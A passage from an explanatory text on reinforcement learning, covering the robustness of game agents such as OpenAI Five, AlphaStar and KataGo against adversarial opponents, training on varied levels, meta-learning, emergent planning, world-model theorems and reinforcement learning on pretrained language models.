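The win rate is less informative about how the agent performs against determined opponents, because in 3,140 of the wins the human team abandoned the game, sometimes as soon as the heroes had been chosen. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because the agent never gives up. Excluding them lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0%, but leaves 4,117 games instead of 7,257.

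More importantly, the average team played only 2.3 games, which hardly tests N0tail's claim about 50. The wins were also concentrated in a few teams. One team won 10 games, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that only three others won three in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, ten wins would take about 1,700 games on average, far more than a team could play in four days. The team with 10 wins must have been much stronger than average or have found an approach that worked repeatedly.

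GamesBeat reports that the teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies that they played about 175 games in total. The figure exaggerates how beatable the agent was, because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to win nothing. Still, it shows how much the agent's win rate depends on its opponents. The agent's average win rate against thousands of casual teams can stay above 99% even if a few teams have learned to beat it regularly.

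A professional team would probably also develop exploitable habits if it had to play exactly the same way for four days while thousands of opponents studied it. People avoid this mainly by changing their play between games, whereas the frozen agent could adapt only within a game, using its memory.

### AlphaStar's matches against people

When AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in December 2018, DeepMind used a different agent from its league in every game, so what a player learned about one agent's habits might not apply to the next. MaNa said afterwards that the games had made him realise how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

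MaNa then won an exhibition game against a new prototype, which had to move a camera around the map as people do and had trained for only seven days. He repeatedly flew a transport with two powerful ground units to the edge of the agent's base. Each time, the agent turned its large army back to defend, and the transport moved out of reach. This delayed the agent's attack while MaNa built a stronger army.

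DeepMind had internally rated agents with the camera view above 7,000, higher than its estimates for either professional. Those ratings came from games within the league, where apparently no opponent had exploited this response enough for training to remove it. But this was one game against an unfinished agent, and the camera may have contributed to the loss.

The later version described in *Nature* played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. In its final test, it won 61 of 90 games against opponents the service matched to its level. The team had cut the 27-day test short because players had begun to identify the agent.

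Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar couldn't prepare for it or tell each other about its weaknesses, as the Dota players did in the Arena. The test also excluded the replacement maps that the game's developer had introduced a few weeks earlier. AlphaStar played only on the four maps that remained from its training.

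### Training agents to expose weaknesses

The exploiters in AlphaStar's league were meant to find its weaknesses before people did. The main agents played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players in the league, favouring those that were hardest to beat. The other 15% were against opponents they had forgotten how to beat and exploiters they had struggled against.

Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games trained against older, weaker versions until it improved. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the policy imitated from human games so that it could find another weakness. League exploiters trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. Neither kind had to be good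 at StarCraft in general, since a strategy that beat only the main agents was still useful for training them.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters in the same simplified setting. They measured the rating of the main agents and the relative population performance of each league. The second measure is one league's expected win rate against another when both use their best mixture of players. A low figure means that the second league can exploit the first.

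| League | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance describes the whole league, so it rises partly because the league has more kinds of player to choose from, whereas the rating describes the main agents, which played people. The rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824, which by the paper's formula means the stronger agent would win roughly 70% of games against the weaker one. However, the test opponents included exploiters from the full league, which may have favoured agents that had trained with similar ones. The larger leagues also contained more agents, so they probably used more experience in total.

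Over the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 hand-picked strategies that the researchers had trained separately, such as attacking early with flying units. Both results suggest that the league made AlphaStar more robust. But the exploiters had to train against agents that kept changing, and an agent is easier to attack once it has finished training and can no longer adapt.

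### Adversarial policies in simulated sport

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tried this attack on simulated robots. Their victims were model-free agents that other researchers had trained by self-play for contests such as sumo wrestling and taking penalty kicks. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new agent, the adversary, solely to beat that victim. The adversary couldn't see inside the victim's network or directly alter the victim's observations. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim.

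In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. Normal blockers stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. An adversarial blocker stopped the runner in 86%, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground and moved its limbs, and the runner lost its balance without being touched.

To find the cause, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversary almost every time, but did worse against normal blockers. It could still run well, but it had failed because the adversary's posture produced observations unlike those of any training opponent, and its network responded badly to them. The attack worked less well in sumo between four-legged robots, whose bodies have fewer joints, so the adversary can manipulate fewer of its opponent's inputs.

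Training the victim against the adversary made it resistant to that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that won by tripping it. Tripping an opponent is a more ordinary way to win, so the extra training had at least removed the strangest failure.

### Go programs that plan ahead

None of these agents plans with a model, so their failures don't show whether planning would help. Go programs such as KataGo can be used to test this. KataGo is a leading open-source program that learned by self-play with a method based on AlphaZero. It has the exact rules built in and searches through possible continuations before each move.

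In 2019, many people thought this made such programs robust. AlphaGo had won all 60 of its online games against professionals. A commenter in gwern's discussion of OpenAI Five argued that AlphaGo's strategy was "not fragile at all", likely because of tree search.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won every test game when KataGo played without search, and over 97% when KataGo searched enough to be stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

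The adversary beats KataGo but isn't good at Go, and it loses to strong amateurs whom KataGo beats. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a KataGo-based program. The same approach worked against other leading Go programs, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to KataGo.

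Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For each one, they trained a new adversary against the defended program:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the known attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive new adversaries | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of network | 78% |

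Some of the defended programs could beat the original adversary, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the new attacks used variations of the same ring-shaped group. The programs had learned to handle the examples they had seen, but not the general rule for when such a group is in danger, which a person can grasp after a few games.

These results are evidence against the lack of a model being the main cause of brittleness. KataGo has a perfect model of Go and still loses to a weak opponent. More search reduced the adversary's win rate from 100% to 72%, but required an enormous amount of computation. Even a search of ten million positions covers only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so it needs a neural network to evaluate the positions where it stops. That network learned from self-play games, in which ring-shaped groups were presumably too rare for it to learn to evaluate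 them well. The value functions of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned from their own training games in much the same way, so an accurate model of Dota or StarCraft would not by itself have corrected their errors.

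## Training on many variations

The Go program KataGo misjudged large rings of stones, presumably because its training games rarely contained them. Developers can fill some gaps like this in an agent's training by varying the games it plays, for example by changing unit strengths, level layouts or characters. Situations that would have been unfamiliar then resemble ones the agent has practised.

Variation also makes shortcuts less useful. In standard Pong, the opponent's paddle shows roughly where the ball is. If that paddle froze at random times during training, an agent that followed it would miss more balls, so training would favour watching the ball instead.

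The amount of experience an agent needs to learn many variations depends on how much of what it learns in one applies to the others. Learning 100 variations would take 100 times as much experience as learning one if nothing carried over, and no extra experience if everything did.

### Random changes to Dota

According to OpenAI, an early Dota agent did badly against people in March 2017 but began to beat them after the developers randomised the units' health, speed, starting level and other properties in its training games. Later, when a test player was consistently beating the one-against-one bot, the developers increased the randomisation, and the player started to lose.

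Randomising health helped, even though people don't play that way, because a fight goes differently when one side is unusually fast or weak. The agent then has to deal with positions that its copies would rarely create in a normal game. OpenAI's robotics team used similar changes to prepare agents trained in simulation for physical robots, whose exact properties a simulator can't reproduce. Researchers call the technique domain randomisation.

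OpenAI describes how it developed the bot but gives no controlled comparison, so longer training between the two sets of games could explain part of the improvement.

OpenAI Five's developers kept these randomisations and added others. Berner and colleagues give the example of Roshan, a powerful creature that stays in one part of the map. Early agents always lost to it, so by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it. The developers therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so even weak agents sometimes won.

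They also swapped, added or removed some of the items in each hero's scripted purchases so that the agent would meet opponents with unusual equipment. But a team with random items usually plays worse than one with carefully chosen items, so the agent saw unusual equipment mostly on weakened opponents.

### Adding heroes

Every Dota hero has different abilities, so the number of possible match-ups grows quickly with the number of heroes. OpenAI (2018) counted 11 million match-ups between two teams of five drawn from a pool of 18 heroes. By the tournament in August 2018, the agent had played about 10,000 years of Dota, or 117 million games at 45 minutes each. That is about ten games per match-up, far too few to learn each one separately.

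Yet OpenAI reported very little slowdown in training when it increased the number of heroes from 5 to 18. Most of what the agent learned about moving, fighting and gathering resources must have applied to many heroes.

OpenAI then spent several weeks training with a larger pool of up to 25 heroes, which raises the number of match-ups to about 824 million. The agent reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI hadn't investigated the cause, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need a better way of matching opponents, or that new heroes might need more time to catch up with those the agent had already mastered. The final version played 17 heroes, because OpenAI removed one whose abilities had changed in a game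 update.

Berner and colleagues later compared agents trained separately on hero pools of different sizes. With 80 heroes, early training progressed about 0.8 times as fast as with 17. They concluded that the larger pool would need about 20% more training time, although a speed of 0.8 implies 25% more.

This result is compatible with the failure with 25 heroes because the two measure different things. To compare the runs fairly, Berner and colleagues tested every agent with the same five heroes. The test therefore shows that practising with 75 other heroes did little harm to the agent's play with those five, but not how well it played the other 75. The runs also covered only early training, when basic skills matter most, while the attempt with 25 heroes aimed at professional level, where the details of each hero probably matter more.

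### Continuing after the rules change

OpenAI Five also had to handle changes to Dota and OpenAI's changes to the agent's inputs and actions. Surgery, the method for carrying a trained network over to a new version, starts by building a network that fits the new version and plays the same way as the old network.

Suppose one unit in the network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the developers want to add an input x₃, such as the time until certain creatures next appear. They give the new input a weight of zero:

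2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0x₃

The result is the same as before, so the agent loses no skill. If the new input is useful, training moves its weight away from zero.

The developers gave new units inside the network random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the units had no effect on the rest of the network at first. If the incoming weights had also been zero, the new units would all have been identical, and training could never have made them do different things. The developers had no exact method for enlarging the agent's recurrent memory, because its output feeds back into itself. When they doubled its size, they gave the new connections random weights small enough not to reduce the agent's skill.

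Surgery also let OpenAI correct design mistakes. In one version, a single output determined both where a hero moved and where it placed wards, and the agent often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. OpenAI split the output into two identical copies, which could then learn separate behaviour.

No choice of starting weights can prepare an agent for new rules or actions. OpenAI introduced many of these to its Dota agent gradually, raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%. When the developers skipped this step for buyback, an action that revives a dead hero for gold, the agent used it badly at first. Because both teams in self-play misused buyback, the agent adapted its whole strategy to such games and became much weaker. Some updates to Dota needed less care because the old policy played well enough under the new rules to adjust through ordinary training.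 OpenAI moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against the champions.

Surgery reduces the training needed after a rule change but doesn't eliminate it, so it isn't evidence that the agent could handle new rules zero-shot. The repeated changes may also have limited the agent's performance. Rerun, which trained from scratch on the final version, overtook OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computation.

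Rerun had trouble with one source of variety, an item called Divine Rapier. The item is very valuable but falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. The agents' skill declined as they began to use it, and they continued to improve after the developers banned it. OpenAI Five didn't have this problem, perhaps because the developers introduced the item later, after heroes had started sharing their rewards fully. Berner and colleagues suspect that an item that can change sides made individual rewards too noisy for Rerun's value function to learn from.

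### How many levels an agent needs

The Dota agent's developers could only guess how much variety was enough. Researchers can measure this more exactly in games with automatically generated levels, by training agents on different numbers of levels and then testing them on new ones.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, the game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained each agent with PPO for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of training levels, and tested it zero-shot. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a simple three-layer network and by a deeper one.

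| Training levels | Three layers: training levels | Three layers: new levels | Deeper: training levels | Deeper: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent with 100 levels practised each one for an average of 2.56 million steps. With unlimited levels, an agent spread the same total number of steps over about two million levels, averaging 128 steps, or roughly one attempt, on each. The deeper network still solved its training levels nearly as often as it did with 100 levels, and it solved new levels far more often. The three-layer network could master 100 levels but failed about a tenth of the time when it had to play thousands.

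Other games needed more levels or more experience. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun, with larger levels and several coins, Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for two billion steps. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, while agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both. The agents with unlimited levels were still improving after two billion steps and leveled off at a score of around 20 after about six billion.

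In the harder CoinRun, agents trained on unlimited levels did better, even during training, than agents trained on the same 100 levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found the same trend in many of the 16 Procgen games. Closing the gap between training and test performance there took as many as 10,000 levels. They attribute the trend to a natural curriculum. A large set of levels includes easy ones, and the skills an agent learns on those help it get through harder ones.

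Training on many levels can reduce the experience an agent needs in games that are hard to explore. For eight of the games, the researchers picked a single level on which an agent acting at random would almost never find a reward. PPO scored zero on all eight after 200 million steps, although it can learn these games when it trains on many levels.

They also tested what happens when levels always come in the same order, as they do in many Atari games. The agent started each episode on the first level and moved to the next when it succeeded. It became competent at the first several levels in most of the games and rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about playing other levels. This makes the failures on altered Atari games less surprising, because an agent can train for 200 million frames on one game and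 still see little variety.

Developers can narrow the gap without adding levels. Agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels scored better on new levels when the researchers penalised large parameters, randomly switched off parts of the network or covered parts of the screen with coloured rectangles. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these, but it slowed learning, so the researchers doubled the training to 512 million steps.

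Varied levels may also make it harder to reuse experience. Rainbow, a Q-learning agent with replay, learned very little in Procgen with its usual settings. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the diversity of the games made Rainbow's updates too noisy. Averaging updates from eight parallel copies helped greatly and let Rainbow beat PPO in several games, but PPO was still much more consistent. Replay's gains in sample efficiency on a single Atari game may therefore not carry over to varied training.

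All of these tests used new levels from the same generator as the training levels. They therefore give little evidence of how agents handle changes the generator never makes, such as moving CoinRun's coin away from the end of the level, as the earlier experiment on wrong aims did.

### Adapting through memory

An agent can't practise every variation, but it may be able to learn to find out which one it faces. This requires memory, because a trained policy without it is a fixed mapping from the current screen to action probabilities. An agent with memory can change its behaviour while its parameters stay fixed, as mentioned in the first section.

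Suppose an agent visits the fork from the first section ten times per episode, and one of the two rooms, chosen at random for each episode, contains a reward of 1. An agent without memory averages 5 points, whatever its policy. An agent with memory can guess once and then use what it found, averaging 9.5. Exploring and remembering therefore earn more reward, so an agent can learn to do both through ordinary trial and error. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn.

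In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the idea on a large scale with an agent called AdA. Its tasks take place in a simulated 3D world, where rules determine what happens when certain coloured objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some tasks hide the rules, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

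Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can apply what it learned to later trials of the same task. In training, AdA had one to six trials per task.

The single-agent version of AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. At 7.5 steps a second, this is about 420 years of experience, between the estimates for single agents from the two versions of AlphaStar. AdA can have trained on at most about a twentieth of the pool, since the shortest trial takes 75 steps. The training system favoured tasks where the agent still had room to improve, which worked much better than picking tasks at random.

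AdA improved with more trials on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one task where combining the wrong objects makes them disappear, it first tried different combinations, then repeated the successful one more efficiently. After eight trials, AdA did almost as well as a version with extra training on the test tasks.

The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 tasks they had designed by hand. Both improved over a few trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's in most tasks. People reported lag while playing, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each improved than of overall skill. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One of these requires using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in the training tasks. The ability to adapt can therefore also fail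 when a task is too different from those in training.

AdA's success depended on both the variety of its training tasks and its type of memory. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than those trained on a pool of 200 million, especially with larger networks. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses everything into one running summary, failed to adapt. AdA used attention, which lets the network look up particular earlier moments.

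AdA isn't purely model-free. Its learning algorithm, Muesli, trains a network to predict rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead and uses those predictions to improve the policy. The Adaptive Agents Team describes this as model-based reinforcement learning, although the network doesn't predict future observations. In principle, an agent could learn to use its memory without these predictions, as in the fork example, but these experiments don't show that a model-free method could have performed as well with the same amount of experience.

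### Planning inside a model-free agent

Memory can also let an agent plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

One study examined DRC, a type of agent whose recurrent network processes each observation three times before the agent acts. DRC has no explicit model, yet earlier researchers had found that it plays better with extra processing time and outperforms MuZero, which plans with a learned model. Those results suggested that DRC plans, but clever rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

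Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the results when it acts. They trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and then tested it for each ability.

To look for plans, the researchers asked from which direction the agent would next step onto each square of the board, and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. Each question has five possible answers, which are up, down, left, right or never. The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the answers from the network's activity at that square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. These probes did much better than probes given only the board, so the network must already have computed much of what the agent would do later.

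The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one example, it started with a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. This fits the definition's requirement that the agent evaluate its plans, but the evidence for such evaluation is mainly individual examples.

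A probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the network's activity. Each probe associates an answer, such as "push the box left", with a pattern of activity. By changing the activity that represented the plan, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan they had chosen. The plans therefore affected the agent's actions. They also emerged during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra processing.

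Training without an explicit model can therefore produce an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions, but this evidence comes from one kind of network in one game. In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance, and the network's grid of units matches the board square by square, which probably makes planning easier to learn. The agent also needed 250 million steps of practice. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent could plan under changed rules.

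### When an agent must have learned a model

Two theorems suggest that sufficiently robust or general agents have to learn something like a model, however they are trained. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. A causal model describes which things influence which others, so it can be used to predict the effects of changing one of them.

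The altered Pong game shows why robustness might require this. In normal play, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, and an agent can do well without learning which follows which. To keep playing well after somebody freezes the paddle, the agent must have learned that the ball's movement doesn't depend on the paddle. If somebody deflects the ball, the agent must detect that its own target has moved. An agent that responds well to every such change has to distinguish causes from correlations.

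*General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) considers a wide range of goals instead of changes in the environment. It assumes that the agent can observe the full state, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent's success on each goal is within some limit of the best possible. It proves that, under these assumptions, the agent's policy contains enough information to recover the environment's transition probabilities approximately, and gives an algorithm for doing so.

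An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will press it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. The best possible agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, so an observer who sees only these choices can infer that the probability is about 70%. An agent guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success could make mistakes when k is close to 70, but it would still have to switch between 68 and 72, so the observer's estimate would be off by at most about two percentage points.

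The theorem doesn't apply to myopic agents, which optimize only for the next step. The paper proves that even an optimal myopic agent needn't learn the transition probabilities. For example, if one button opens the door 70% of the time and another 40%, the agent only needs to learn that the first works more often.

The 2025 theorem differs from older results such as Savage's 1954 theorem, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and maximised expected utility. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at its goals, so it concerns the environment's actual probabilities.

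This work has continued in 2026. *What Capable Agents Must Know* seeks similar theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair have applied information theory to the world models of agents that maximise reward.

The theorems don't give a reason to prefer model-based training, since a model-free method could also produce an agent that satisfies their conditions. They also don't show how much experience either kind of training would need. In the 2025 theorem, "contains a model" means only that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices across many goals. The agent doesn't need a separate component that predicts the next state, and it doesn't need to use such predictions to plan.

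The theorems' conditions are also strict. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each pursued essentially one goal, winning, in games that hide much of the state, so the 2025 theorem doesn't cover them. Most of the Atari agents in the HackAtari tests failed after small changes, so they aren't robust enough for the 2024 theorem to apply. KataGo's losses show that having a model doesn't guarantee robustness.

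## Starting from pretrained models

Most of the agents described so far began with random parameters. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to large language models, which have already learned from an enormous amount of text. This pretraining greatly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to improve at a task, but a fair comparison with other learners has to account for the text.

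A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for that token are its policy. The task usually has an answer that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, developers estimate how good a policy is by sampling answers from the current model and averaging one reward per answer.

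A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. This is the policy gradient from the first section, with the group's mean reward as the baseline instead of a value function.

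GRPO is model-free because it doesn't predict what the environment will do. In a maths problem there is little to predict, since the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. There is more to predict when an agent operates a web browser or plays a game. Pretraining also makes the distinction between model-free and model-based methods less clear, because a network that predicts text about physics or chess must learn something about which events or moves tend to follow others. The lack of an explicit model is therefore less informative about a language model than about an Atari agent.

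### Exploration with a head start

Ordinary sampling from a pretrained model is often enough to find a correct answer. A random policy choosing from 100,000 tokens would find a correct three-token answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that got about 10% of its attempts right on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, before any reinforcement learning.

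This average hides problems that the model almost never solves. A group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct answer if the model solves the problem 10% of the time, but only a 0.8% chance if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every answer in a group is wrong, the average reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the rewards, like the agent that has never opened the 20-choice lock.

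The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that pretraining avoids the exploration problem without solving it. When a base model succeeds too rarely, developers first train it on examples that resemble the target task, a stage called mid-training. These examples serve much the same purpose as AlphaStar's human games.

### The information in a pass or a fail

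If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

An attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, which is the maximum. At 1%, the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. A rare success is informative, but 99 attempts in 100 end in a failure that the model could have expected. About 12 attempts at 1% therefore provide as much information as one at 50%. The average is also about 0.08 bits at 99%, where successes are the expected results. Random attempts at the 20-choice lock provide about 0.00002 bits each.

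This is another reason self-play works well. Evenly matched opponents each win about half their games, so each result provides close to one bit of information. In Dota, however, that is one bit for about 20,000 decisions.

In pretraining, every token provides information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a token provides at most 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. Reasoning models were writing over 10,000 tokens per problem, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token if the only feedback was pass or fail. For long software tasks, Ord guessed that each attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the figure to a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning had reduced the information available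 per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

Ord noted that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. Developers can also provide more than one bit by giving credit for partial success. The bits differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes the related argument that policy gradients can supply only a few bits of new information per attempt, however large the model is. Each update is a direction multiplied by the attempt's single advantage. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so only the advantage carries new information about which answers are right.

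The lab used this argument to predict that reinforcement learning needs very little storage. In one experiment, it trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, which provides about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest version, which trained three million parameters, did as well as training the whole model.

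The result fits the argument but isn't a precise test of it. The lab cites earlier work that found a network can store about two bits per parameter, so three million parameters could have held almost 19 times the estimated amount. The experiment would probably have had the same result even if each attempt had provided several bits.

The lab also says the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A model-based agent also learns to predict its observations, so it could learn more from each attempt, as EfficientZero did in Atari. The benefit would be smaller for a maths problem, because the model itself writes all the text after the question.

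### Few bits, but useful ones

By DeepSeek's count, its reasoning model R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, that is less than a megabyte. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining provided about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or almost four terabytes. If only the number of bits mattered, reinforcement learning should have made hardly any difference.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count but points out that language models often improve substantially within ten updates. It argues that this happens because the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, while most of the information in pretraining concerns incidental details of wording. As evidence, it says that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation provides information on every token. The post is explicitly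 speculative and reports no experiments.

If this explanation is right, it also accounts for much of the inefficiency described in earlier sections. An Atari agent that starts with random parameters has to learn from rewards what the objects on the screen are, how they move and how to play. Pretraining has already given a language model most of the knowledge it needs, so a few bits of relevant information from rewards are enough. According to the post, though, rewards alone could not teach a model language from scratch.

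The post is less convincing about old data. It says language models are extremely sensitive to slightly outdated training data, while Atari agents learn from old data without difficulty, and it attributes the difference to how much the language models have already learned. But Atari agents with replay mostly use Q-learning, which tolerates old data better than policy gradients do. OpenAI Five, a policy-gradient agent that started from random parameters, was also sensitive to old data. The learning algorithm may therefore matter more than pretraining.

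In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord later estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that using 10,000 times more computation in training improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) that little data supports this comparison, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Both papers concern computation, so they are only indirect evidence about how many attempts a model needs.

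### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides striking evidence that a pretrained model needs little new data. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, on a single geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

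Training on one problem still involved many attempts. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each round, or about two million over 2,000 rounds. Some of the gains came quickly, though. When trained on a different problem, the model reached 64.0% after 20 rounds, or about 20,000 attempts.

Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. The base model gave a final answer in the required format only 60% of the time, and sometimes it repeated a word until it reached its length limit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it for any readable answer, right or wrong, its score rose to about 65%, which accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain. A bonus for varied output, without any reward, raised the score to 63.4% within 20 rounds.

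Correct answers added about seven to nine percentage points on MATH500. The score kept rising even after the model could solve the one problem it trained on almost every time, when the results carried hardly any information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonus for varied output made the model try new ways of solving the problem, while the reward kept its answers correct.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different family, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on one problem, and to 43.2% after training on 1,209. Thinking Machines Lab avoided Qwen models in its main maths experiments because their pretraining included data that improves their maths, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A single problem may be enough only when the base model already has most of the skill.

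### New abilities or more reliable ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

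A model can guess the right answer to a maths problem, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. They concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

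Even so, greater reliability can make a big practical difference. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the task as rarely as random play opens the 20-choice lock, which is too rarely to be useful. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 82% of the time.

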